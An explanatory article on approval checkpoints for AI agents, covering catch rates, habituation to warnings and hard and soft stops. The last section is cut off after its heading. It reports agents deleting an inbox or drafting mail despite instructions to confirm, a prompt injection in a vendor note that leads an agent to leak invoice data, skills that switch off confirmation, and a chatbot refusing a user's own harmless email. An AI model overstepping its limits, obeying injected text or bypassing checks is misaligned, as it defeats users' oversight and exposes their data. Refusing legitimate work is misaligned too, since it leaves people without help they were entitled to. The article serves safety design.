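# Approval steps in AI-assisted work: matching checkpoints to risk, and why frequent ones lose force

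## What an approval step does and how to tell whether it works

An approval step is a point at which software stops and waits for a person to decide whether it may continue. Approval steps such as the "Delete this file?" box are much older than artificial intelligence, but AI agents have given them a larger role. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a mail account, a file system or a payment service. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compared 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent worked. A *checkpoint* is any point at which software informs a person about an action, asks for a decision on it or blocks it. A *permission prompt* is a checkpoint at which an agent asks the user to allow or deny one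 action.

Suppose a small-business owner asks an AI assistant to answer the week's supplier mail, update the invoice spreadsheet, delete old newsletters and pay whatever is due. The software could put a checkpoint before any step of this work. It could ask once before opening the mailbox. It could show each reply in full on a *review screen*, where the owner can read and edit it before it is sent. It could save the spreadsheet without asking, since the owner can restore yesterday's version, but stop for approval before emptying the trash or making a payment, since neither is easy to undo.

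Commercial agents differ in when they stop for approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five of them in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that had a permission attached. Its agent mode, which works through a remote browser, gave the user nothing to approve or deny and opened Gmail freely. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though its permission was set to "Needs approval".

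Telling an agent to ask before acting does not create a checkpoint. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, told an autonomous agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, and it deleted her inbox anyway. According to Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The instruction had worked on a small test list, but her real inbox was too large for it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, concludes that a plain-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

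### Three jobs

One job of an approval step is to catch the system's errors. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, and this approval prompt is the last chance to stop the raw data from going out.

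An approval step should also catch the user's own mistakes. The business owner might type 2,000 instead of 200, or forget that the newsletter folder also holds a contract. The assistant then does exactly what she asked, so a check that looks only for departures from her request misses the mistake. A prompt that shows her the consequence ("delete 412 messages, 3 with attachments") helps much more than one that repeats her request.

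Finally, an approval step records who consented. If each click is logged with a name and time, a bank or an auditor can later establish who authorized a payment. Ahmed quotes the researcher Kate Crawford on "accountability laundering", in which a company blames the algorithm for a failure. A log of who approved what makes that excuse harder to use, but it can just as easily shift the blame to a user who had no way to judge the request.

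An approval step can record consent perfectly while failing to stop unwanted actions. In Yan's experiment, 34 people without a software background decided whether to approve each of 18 actions in an agent's simulated day. Seven of the actions were *overreach*, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants approved 96 of the 238 prompts for these actions. Each approval would leave a complete record of consent to something the task had never called for. Regulators face the same problem. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways of testing a system against the European Union's rules on human oversight. An auditor can run an experiment on whether the oversight is effective or work through a checklist, with items such as training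 for the overseer and a stop button, but a system could pass the checklist even if its overseer never stopped anything.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Four quantities describe a reviewer's performance, and people often quote only the one that is easiest to collect. The *approval rate* is the share of requests that the reviewer approves. The *base rate* is the share of requests that are harmful or wrong. The *catch rate* is the share of harmful or wrong requests that the reviewer stops. The *wrongful rejection rate* is the share of acceptable requests that the reviewer refuses.

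Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are harmful. One reviewer reads carefully, stops 9 of the 10 and rejects nothing else, while another always clicks yes.

| | Careful reviewer | Reviewer who always clicks yes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 0 of 990 | 0 of 990 |
| Approval rate | 99.1% | 100% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 0% |

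The approval rates differ by less than one point and the catch rates by 90. With *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *w* for the rate of wrongful rejection, the relation is:

approval rate = 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*w*

When *b* is small, the catch rate has little effect on the total. Calculating the catch rate from the approval rate requires knowing both *b* and *w*.

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether users catch harmful actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, a figure the industry now cites. Anthropic grants that most of these prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but takes the high rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. If 1% of prompts are harmful, then out of 1,000 prompts users reject 30, and those 30 could include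 all 10 harmful ones or none, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 100% to zero. Anthropic may well be right about its users, but its better evidence comes from a test that showed a dangerous command to 1,053 paid testers.

When harmful requests outnumber rejections, the approval rate limits the share of harmful requests that users could have caught. If 10% of prompts were harmful and users rejected only 3% of all prompts, they could have caught at most three in ten harmful requests.

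A high catch rate doesn't prove that review is good either, since a reviewer who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100%. Hossain and colleagues therefore report approvals of unsafe and legitimate requests side by side. With a conventional prompt that gave a short description of the action, their participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests and 110 of 120 legitimate ones. Their catch rate was 45%, their wrongful rejection rate about 8% and their overall approval rate 73%. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, unlike in any real workplace. If the same people reviewed in the same way when only 1% of requests were unsafe, their approval rate would rise by 18 points to about 91%, and only about 5% of their rejections would be of unsafe requests. In practice, rarity probably does change how people review, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger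 when violations are rare.

All of these measures except the approval rate also depend on what counts as wrong. Yan counts any action outside the assigned task as overreach. By that standard, 30 of the 34 participants failed when they let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would consider good service. Only 7 of the 34 let it post publicly that the user was away. Anyone measuring a checkpoint has to decide beforehand whether a wrong action is one that falls outside the task, goes against the user's wishes or causes actual damage, because the choice can change the catch rate considerably.

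### Finding out the catch rate

The most direct way to test an approval step is to insert requests known to be bad and count how many the reviewer stops, as airports do with test items in baggage screening. The software must prevent approved test requests from taking effect. Small tests give imprecise results. A reviewer who stops 18 of 20 planted requests has a measured catch rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

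Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the system's own. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a ratio for checking this in software security. It divides the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own flaws by the miss rate on flaws from an independent source. A reviewer who misses 10% of the planted flaws and 30% of the system's own has a ratio of 3, so the planted test greatly overstates how well that reviewer catches the system's own flaws. Ghanem developed the ratio mainly for AI models that check other models, but adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. A reviewer can easily lose independence this way when a permission prompt includes the agent's own reassuring description.

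When automated monitors screen an agent's actions before a person does, the test has to cover both the monitors and the human reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, then measuring what share gets past both and how much time passes between the agent's action and the repair. It estimates that less than 0.01% of agent activity at Anthropic reaches a dedicated human safety reviewer, so those reviewers' catch rate applies only to that small fraction.

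Auditing approved actions later is a way to estimate the catch rate without planting errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that companies record, for each piece of AI-generated work, whether a person reviewed it, what defects turned up, how severe they were, and whether someone found them during review, after it or in production. The estimated catch rate is the number of defects found in review divided by the number found in total. It runs high because the total leaves out defects that nobody finds. If a reviewer stops 4 of 10 harmful requests and the audit finds 3 of the 6 that the reviewer approved, the estimate is 4 out of 7, or 57%, but the true rate is 40%.

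Decision times are easy to collect but are weaker evidence. Someone who approves a long command after half a second can hardly have read it, but beyond such cases decision time is a poor guide to how carefully people review requests. Hossain and colleagues compared four layouts of the approval screen. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 39 seconds with a full log of the agent's earlier steps, and the log group approved fewer unsafe requests. But a layout that organized the same log around the consequence of the action took 33 seconds, and unsafe approvals were no more frequent with it (24%, against 33% with the full log, a difference that could be chance).

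Another partial sign that people are reading requests is that they reject some kinds more often than others. Someone who clicks without looking should reject all kinds about equally often. Anthropic reports that its users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents and 3% of single permission requests. Users could be approving the single requests reflexively, but a simpler explanation is that a plan contains more to disagree with. Yan's participants approved 94% of the actions that the task required and 40% of those that overreached, so they clearly distinguished the two to some degree.

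Reviewers' self-reports are weaker evidence still. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners about permission requests. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share who have become less careful is higher than 34%.

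Some oversight also happens outside approval prompts. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a study by Anthropic in which experienced users let the agent run longer without approving each step but interrupted it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase in interruptions as small. Either way, counting approval clicks misses the oversight of a user who has stopped approving each step to watch the work as a whole.

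### When scrutiny declines

A low catch rate does not by itself show that the reviewer was careless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that script run. Even the most attentive reviewer can miss the harm in such a prompt, or in the request to send the auditor a file, where the tool, the recipient and the file name are all in order.

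When attention does fail, it can fail in three ways.

*Habituation* means responding less to a stimulus as it is repeated. A business owner who has seen forty identical approval boxes in a day hardly notices the forty-first.

A *habit* is a learned response that a familiar situation triggers without a decision. A reviewer may notice the approval box and still click "approve" before considering what that would allow.

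*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable. A complacent reviewer still notices the approval prompt and makes a decision, but she skims the details because the last two hundred requests were fine.

Practitioners call all of this *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term for people who, over time, "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", and Wang and colleagues write of users who become "OK-button machines". Both descriptions fit all three causes, so diagnosing approval fatigue does not identify the remedy. Redesigning the approval box may help someone who has stopped noticing it but do nothing for someone who reads every word and expects no error.

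## The range of checkpoints, from passive notices to hard stops

An approval click is only one way to involve a person in a decision. Software can ask for much less, such as a glance at a notice, or much more, such as a colleague's agreement. It can also block an action no matter what the user clicks. The eleven types of checkpoint below cover most of this range, listed roughly in order of the effort they require from the user.

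| Type | What the user must do | Error it can catch | Cost | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Nothing now; read the log later | A repeated error, or one she can still repair | Almost none until someone reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Passive indicator | Notice an icon, color or message while working | One she already half suspects | Some screen space | She is looking elsewhere |
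| Preview of the change | Compare the planned change with what she wanted | Wrong file, amount or recipient | Seconds per action | The preview omits the part that matters |
| Delayed execution with undo | Nothing, or press "undo" in time | A slip she notices at once | A short delay on every action | The delay ends before she notices |
| Yes/no prompt | Choose one of two buttons | An action she did not expect | An interruption | She clicks "yes" without reading |
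| Attestation checkbox | Declare that she has reviewed the work | None directly; it records who took responsibility | A click, and possibly liability | She ticks the box without reviewing |
| Review screen | Read the work in full and edit it | Errors of content, such as a wrong price in a reply | Minutes per item | She skims, or the work is too long |
| Typed confirmation | Type a name, number or phrase | Wrong target | Several seconds and some irritation | She pastes the text, or types the same word every time |
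| Enforced wait | Wait until the button becomes active | Errors of haste | The same wait for right and wrong actions | She looks away and clicks when the time is up |
| Second approver | Get another person to agree | One that the first person overlooked | Two people's time, and a queue | The second person trusts the first |
| Hard stop | Find another route, or ask someone to change the limit | Anything that the rule describes | Legitimate exceptions wait or fail | The limit is too loose, or covers the wrong thing |

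The order is rough because the effort each checkpoint requires depends on the case. A hard stop takes no effort from the owner when it blocks a payment she never meant to make, but it may take more than any other type if the payment is genuine and due today.

Logs and undo buttons help only after the decision, so they suit actions that the owner can still reverse. Being consulted before an action and being able to stop it once it starts are separate protections, and Summer Yue had neither when OpenClaw deleted her inbox. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, has a companion report on AI agents that lists human oversight and interruptibility as two of its ten principles.

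The effect of a typed confirmation depends largely on what the user has to type. If the owner types "DELETE" every time, she soon does it without looking. Having to type the folder's name at least makes her check which folder it is. Hospitals have tested similar prompts as a way to prevent orders for the wrong patient. But typing the name doesn't help an owner who picks the folder she intended and has forgotten that it holds a contract.

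Confirmation boxes designed for people can also fail when an AI agent controls the mouse, because the agent can click "OK" on the mail program's own "Delete permanently?" box without the owner seeing it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a simple click can be a high-risk action if it confirms something destructive. The agent's software therefore has to stop before that click and ask the owner. Chen and colleagues also warn that a program's state can change between a check and the action that follows. A preview that correctly lists 412 newsletters may be out of date by the time the agent empties the folder.

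### Passive and active warnings

A passive warning lets the user keep working, while an active one interrupts her until she responds. Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, compared the two using phishing, in which a fake website collects people's passwords. Their sixty participants thought they were in a study of online shopping. After buying something with their own account and money, they checked their email and found a message that imitated Amazon or eBay. It linked to a fake login page that the researchers had set the browsers to flag.

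Forty participants used browsers with an active warning, which made them choose between leaving the site and continuing. Ten saw a passive warning, a pop-up box with no choices or recommendation, and ten saw no warning. Nearly everyone (97%) fell for at least one of the emails. Of those who then saw an active warning, 79% heeded it, but only one person heeded the passive warning.

In a group of only ten, one person in ten is compatible with a true rate as high as about 45%, which is still far below 79%. Egelman and colleagues also assigned people to groups by the browser they already used rather than at random, although the groups were similar in age, gender and internet use. A bigger limitation is that the active warnings differed from the passive one in several ways at once. They interrupted the user and offered a choice, and the one in Internet Explorer filled the screen and recommended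 closing the page. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the interruption from that of clear advice, although advice does little for people who don't look at it.

Passive signals are probably weakest when the user has to notice that something is missing. SiteKey, a login system introduced in 2005, showed customers a picture they had chosen earlier, and they were supposed to withhold their password if the picture was missing. Egelman and colleagues cite a study in which 92% of participants logged in anyway. The true figure may be lower, because some people declined to take part over privacy concerns and those who remained may have been less cautious. An AI assistant that marks checked payments as "verified" and leaves the others blank relies on the same kind of signal.

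Active warnings also work outside the laboratory. *Alice in Warningland* used data from Firefox and Chrome on more than 25 million security warnings. Users continued through a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about SSL, the technology that encrypts a connection to a website. These figures are hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' claim that users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings without reading them. Some warnings are false alarms, so continuing is not always a mistake.

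Most people see phishing warnings only occasionally, but Wang and colleagues report that a single coding task can trigger dozens of permission prompts. People may therefore pay less attention to an active prompt from an agent than to an active warning from a browser.

### Soft stops, hard stops and the Citigroup error

A *soft stop* is a warning that the user can override. A *hard stop* is a block that the user cannot override at that point, although someone with more authority may be able to lift it or change its limit. The warnings in the browser experiment were soft stops at most, since anyone could continue to the fake page.

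On 2 May 2022, a single typing error at Citigroup's London trading business triggered both kinds of checkpoint. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million over its trading controls. No AI agent was involved, but the case shows in unusual detail how an obvious error can get through a series of checkpoints.

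According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, which created a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion.

The screen should have revealed the mistake. One field normally showed the total value, but the system could not get the index price, so it multiplied the 58 million units by −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and continued, although other fields showed the correct total.

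At 08:56 a pop-up showed a trader 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. The pop-up offered two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down.

The hard blocks, which applied to any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, then stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. The other 291 orders went on to a second box, headed "Final Trade Confirmation". It gave the correct total for those orders, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell. The trader clicked "OK". The orders began to reach the trading algorithm at 08:56:40, at most 40 seconds after the first pop-up.

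London had a soft stop at $100 million on the total value of a basket, but no hard stop. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard stop since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, and the FCA concluded that such a limit in London would have prevented the incident. The PRA notes that the soft stop's message was at the bottom of the list of 711 and said only that the system could not find the total because market data were missing. A safer design would block the trade when the total is missing, since the check has not taken place.

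Citigroup added a $4 billion limit to the London system eleven days after the error. That limit would stop a $444 billion basket, but a trader who typed $580 million instead of $58 million would still be under it. A hard stop has to allow the largest legitimate action, so it catches gross errors and leaves moderate ones to previews and soft stops.

A loosened limit can also stay loose without anyone deciding that it should. Another Citigroup control suspended trading in a stock when its price moved by a set percentage. In March 2020 the firm raised that percentage from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the change until after the error. The FCA found that the old setting would have suspended more of the orders.

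Delay prevented most of the damage, because the algorithm was set to spread the sales over the day and other controls suspended many of the orders as they ran. By the time the trader cancelled the trade at 09:10, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of the $189 billion of shares that had reached the algorithm. The firm lost $48 million, and an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

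Hard stops can also delay urgent work, including medical treatment. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies of software that alerts doctors when they prescribe, almost all of which reported better prescribing. One of them, a trial by Strom and colleagues (2010), tested a nearly "hard stop" against ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because the combination can cause bleeding. The alert reduced such orders, but it also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, and the researchers ended the trial early.

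The four delays show that the approval and catch rates in the previous section leave out the harm from a wrongful block, which can be as serious as the error the block is meant to prevent. A doctor facing a soft stop could have given the reason and gone ahead. The delays do not prove that the alert did more harm than good, since some of the orders it prevented might have caused bleeding.

An alert can also change behavior as intended and still have a bad result. In another study in the same review, surgical site infections rose after the introduction of an alert meant to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

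### Why a second check may add little

Asking a second person to approve looks like a way to get the protection of a hard stop while still allowing exceptions. How much it adds depends on whether the second person would catch the errors that the first one missed:

share of errors that pass both = *m*₁ × *m*₂

Here *m*₁ is the first reviewer's miss rate, and *m*₂ is the second reviewer's miss rate on the errors the first missed. Suppose two nurses check the dose of a medicine, and each working alone would miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, 4% of errors pass both. But if the second nurse sees the first one's signature, checks properly a quarter of the time and otherwise just agrees, her miss rate on the remaining errors rises to 80%. Then 16% of all errors pass both nurses, compared with 20% for one nurse alone.

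For *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), Sanko and Tian needed labels for some 2,000 lines of instructions to AI agents. Sanko and a language model each labeled 1,000 of the lines without seeing the other's choices, and the labels were then compared. For about 1,000 others, the model proposed labels and Sanko reviewed them, changing 8.4% in one set and 4.0% in another. Sanko and Tian do not count agreement on the reviewed labels as evidence of reliability, because a proposed label can anchor the reviewer.

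Two checks can also fail together because they rely on the same information. At Citigroup, the trader checked the value of the basket, but the figure on the screen was the mistaken entry multiplied by −1, so the check could not reveal the mistake.

The firm also had two teams watching trades as they happened. One was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The other team's software filtered out most of the relevant alerts. That team emailed the covering desk about the matter 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

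The trader found the error by checking a different source, a risk system that displayed the firm's actual positions. When the trader opened it at 09:07, they expected to see that the firm held about $1.1 billion more in shares than it had sold. The system instead showed that the firm had sold $800 million more than it held, and the figure was growing quickly. Similarly, a second approver for an AI agent's payment would learn more from the supplier's original invoice than from the agent's summary of it.

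### The range in current AI agents

OpenAI's system card for Operator, a browser agent released in early 2025, describes three tiers of control. Operator asks the user to confirm some actions with a yes/no prompt, requires her to supervise it in a "watch mode" on some sites, and refuses some tasks altogether, which is a hard stop. Watch mode has no exact equivalent in the table, because the user has to be present but does not decide on each step. She can catch an error only if she recognizes it quickly enough to step in, which is harder than answering a question about a single action.

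Other agents use less of the range. Michael and Roesner found that the five commercial agents they tested tend toward two extremes. At one, the agent keeps asking the user to approve actions. At the other, a language model makes the decisions, and the user has little control over them or knowledge of how the model makes them. Four of the five agents asked the user for approval at least some of the time.

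By contrast, only three of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed rely on the user to decide while the agent is running. Twelve try to reduce the work of setting permissions, for instance by letting users write rules in ordinary language or predicting them from the user's request. Twelve enforce permissions without leaving the decision to a language model, but none of those both requires little work from the user and defines its rules in precise formal terms.

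Most of the commercial agents let users edit permissions later, but only six of the 21 proposals clearly do. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, was a partial exception among the commercial agents. Once a user had let it read or delete the files in a folder, Michael and Roesner could find no way within the app to withdraw that permission, and it still applied when the user reopened an old session. A single click on a yes/no prompt can therefore authorize far more than the immediate action.

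Hard stops in these products can misfire, much as the drug alert did. When Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send an email whose text resembled an attack on AI agents, it refused and cited OpenAI's safety checks, even though they had written the message themselves and wanted to send it.

### Enforced and requested checkpoints

Some checkpoints are enforced by software, while others are only instructions to the model. Yue's order to OpenClaw was only an instruction. The language model read it along with everything else, and no software blocked the model's access to the mailbox. Many products encourage users to rely on such instructions. The coding agents Claude Code and Cursor, for example, let users write standing rules in a file that the agent reads. Wang and colleagues consider such rules "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

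An enforced checkpoint needs a program that the agent's requests must pass through. Yan built one that sits between an agent and its tools. When the agent requests a tool, the program looks up what the tool can do, such as delete or spend, and checks the user's rule for that kind of action. It then forwards the request, blocks it or asks the user. If it finds no rule, or cannot determine what the tool does, it asks the user. The agent cannot get around the program by persuasion, because a request reaches the tool only if the program forwards it.

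Enforcement guarantees that the software applies a rule, but it may be the wrong rule. Yan's program uses a language model to infer what each tool can do from its name and description. On 100 tools it had not seen before, its classification of the main action matched human judgments 90% of the time. If it confidently classifies a tool that deletes files as read-only, it will apply the rule for reading every time.

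Other people's text can also cancel requested checkpoints. An agent *skill* is a reusable package of instructions that an agent loads when a task requires it, and people copy skills widely. Sanko and Tian searched 1.53 million English-language skills for lines that affect human oversight. They call a line "loosening" if it reduces human control, such as an instruction to push code without confirmation, and "tightening" if it preserves or increases that control.

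About one skill in seventeen contained a loosening line, roughly 88,000 in all. This estimate comes from an automated detector that, in a test, missed about four in ten loosening lines and was wrong about three in ten of those it flagged. Most of these lines are not malicious. The people who write them usually want a job to run without interruption. The most common kind (34%) adds a command option that answers the command's prompts in advance. Another 27% tell the agent not to ask for confirmation, and 16% tell it to keep going where it would otherwise stop. But 70% apply in all circumstances, although the writers could have limited them to particular ones, such as an automated test.

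After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, Sanko and Tian found that 36% of lines with wording related to oversight tightened it and 13% loosened it. Nearly half of the tightening lines instruct the agent to get confirmation, and only 1% instruct it to stop when something blocks it. Sanko and Tian did not measure how often agents obey these instructions, so a skill with many tightening lines may protect its user no better than Yue's instruction did.

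Lines that loosen oversight are also more common where they could do more damage. Skills that run system commands, install software or use administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing one, compared with other skills that had the same amount of oversight language. They did not have more lines that tighten oversight to offset this.

Most users will never see the lines in a skill that loosen oversight. Among the groups of near-identical skills that contain such lines, 2.4% account for half of all the copies, and people who copy a skill rarely change what it says about oversight. The available scanners don't help much. The two that Sanko and Tian tested look for attacks, and they found at most 46% of the loosening lines, while more than 60% of their alarms were false. When Sanko and Tian asked the language model behind the scanners about oversight instead, it found 61% of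 the lines, and about 30% of its alarms were false.

A skill can remove a requested checkpoint, and it can also steer an agent around some enforced ones. Many commands ask before overwriting something, but adding "--force" skips the question. This is a soft stop, which an agent can override if it has permission to run the command. For a stop to bind the agent, its override must be somewhere only the user can reach, such as a button in a window the agent does not control.

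## How repeated prompts stop being noticed

Even a prompt that no agent can bypass is useful only if the user notices it, and people notice a familiar prompt less and less. This process, called habituation, occurs in all kinds of animals and even in plants. The *Mimosa* folds its leaves when touched, but stops doing so if repeated touches do no harm. *Habituation as optimal filtering* explains that folding interferes with photosynthesis, so a plant that reacted to every raindrop would grow less.

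A business owner who studied each of forty identical approval boxes would get little else done. Ignoring them does her no harm until one of them matters.

### The features of habituation

Thompson and Spencer first listed the features of habituation in 1966, and Rankin and colleagues revised the list in 2009. Repeating a stimulus weakens the response until it levels off. After a pause, the response recovers at least partly. If the repetitions then resume, it falls faster or further than before. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes these features and adds that the response declines faster when the repetitions are more frequent.

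Habituation also spreads to similar stimuli, but a strong, unfamiliar stimulus can bring the response back. *Learning in Plants* lists both features and notes that habituation happens faster when the stimulus is weak.

Suppose the owner's assistant asks her for approval all day. By lunchtime she hardly notices the approval box. The next morning she reads the first one or two requests again, but she stops reading sooner than she did the day before. When her accounting program shows a similar box for the first time, she gives it the same brief glance. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that habituation can be limited to the context in which it developed, so she might still read the same request on her phone.

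The 2009 definition of habituation, quoted in *Habituation to pain*, excludes any decline in response caused by tired senses or muscles. Tired and habituated people both respond better after a night's rest, so recovery alone does not distinguish them. A better test is to show the person something new without a rest, since a habituated person will respond normally and a tired one will respond weakly. A break may be all a tired reviewer needs, but a habituated reviewer will soon overlook the same prompt again.

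### Attention to warnings over five days

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) observed habituation to security warnings using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen levels. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and declined further after that.

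People can recognize a repeated warning at a glance and still respond safely, so they are not necessarily ignoring it from the second time on. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges this possibility and tests attention and behavior in two separate experiments.

In the first, 15 people aged 19 to 29 lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days, while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how severe the content was. Twenty warnings appeared four times a day and always looked the same. Another twenty also appeared four times a day but looked different each time. One version had a warning symbol, one had a red background, one jiggled and one grew. The remaining images showed ordinary software and included 20 new ones each day. The researchers used the new images as a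 baseline to separate habituation from tiredness, which would have weakened the response to those images too.

Within each day, activity in the visual areas fell as the warnings repeated. From the first day to the fifth, the average number of times participants' eyes stopped on an image also fell, from 9.1 to 7.4, and the time their eyes rested on it fell from 2.35 to 2.08 seconds. The decline is statistically clear but modest, since on the last day they were still looking for two of the three seconds. But they had to rate each image, which gave them a reason to look that a busy user doesn't have.

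Attention partly recovered overnight. Between a warning's last showing on one day and its first on the next, the number of stops rose by 0.37 on average, about half of what participants typically lost over a day's four showings. By the fifth day, the scans no longer showed a significant recovery. The eye tracking suggested that the recovery shrank from day to day, but the scans did not confirm this trend.

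In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) conclude that people habituate because of an automatic response in the brain and not because of "willful carelessness". The scans do support the idea that attention fades without a conscious decision. But they provide little evidence about carelessness, because the people in the scanner only rated warnings and never had to decide whether to heed one.

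### Three weeks of phone warnings

For the second experiment, Vance and colleagues built an app store for Android phones and told students that it had no connection with the research team. Every weekday for three weeks, the students had to install three apps from the store and rank them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Some were harmless, such as setting an alarm. The researchers told students not to install any app that requested permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these four permissions, and the researchers warned them that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many risky apps.

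Of 134 students, 102 took part long enough to be included in the results. They saw an average of 4.7 warnings per weekday, and more than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. The researchers measured the catch rate, which is how often students refused apps with a forbidden permission.

| Warning | Catch rate at the start | Catch rate after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always looked the same (55 students) | 87% | 55% |
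| Changed its appearance (47 students) | 87% | 76% |

The decline was gradual. Vance and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the odds of refusing a risky app, meaning the chance that a student refused it divided by the chance that they installed it. For the warning that always looked the same, and leaving aside the effect of breaks, their estimates give roughly:

odds of refusing = 8 × 0.973ⁿ

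Here *n* is the number of warnings the student has already seen. Each warning lowers the odds by only 2.7%, but they start at 8 to 1 and fall to just above even after 71 warnings, the average for the three weeks. An agent that asks for approval fifty times a day would reach 71 requests on the second day, although its users might not follow the same curve.

Breaks seemed to help here too. The odds of refusing were about twice as high when a warning followed a break of at least a day, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be close to zero.

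Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so they could have noticed later warnings but decided there was no real danger. Vance and colleagues reply that students in both groups had the same experience, yet the catch rate stayed much higher when the warning kept changing. This is a good argument that habituation caused the 21-point gap between the groups. But it does not explain why the catch rate also fell by 11 points among students whose warning kept changing, and whatever caused that decline probably affected the other group too.

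### Warnings that change their appearance

By this measure, changing the warning's appearance prevented about two thirds of the decline (21 of 32 points). Both groups started at 87%, which suggests that the changing warnings worked because they were unfamiliar rather than more alarming. The benefit looks smaller in the scanner, where participants' eyes made about 0.31 fewer stops with each repetition within a day on a warning that stayed the same, and 0.20 fewer on one that changed.

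Of the twelve warning variations developed in *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016), only four held attention better than the rest. The phone experiment used sixteen, half of them animated, and switched to a different set of four every four days. Those sixteen covered about 70 warnings per student. An agent that asks for approval dozens of times during a single task could go through all of them in an hour. It is unknown whether they would still attract attention after that, or what effect they would have had on the students after the third week.

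A new appearance also adds no information. It may get the owner to look at a request to run "python3 setup.py", but she still can't tell what the script will do. It doesn't help her decide which requests deserve her attention either, because the harmless ones change their appearance too. The analysis of the phone experiment covered only risky apps, so it could not show whether the changing appearance led students to refuse more harmless ones.

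Warnings that keep changing their appearance can also irritate people. In *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018), Anderson says the challenge is to get people to pay attention "without being annoyed". Vance advises designers first to show as few warnings as they can, and only then to vary how they look.

### How habituation spreads to similar prompts

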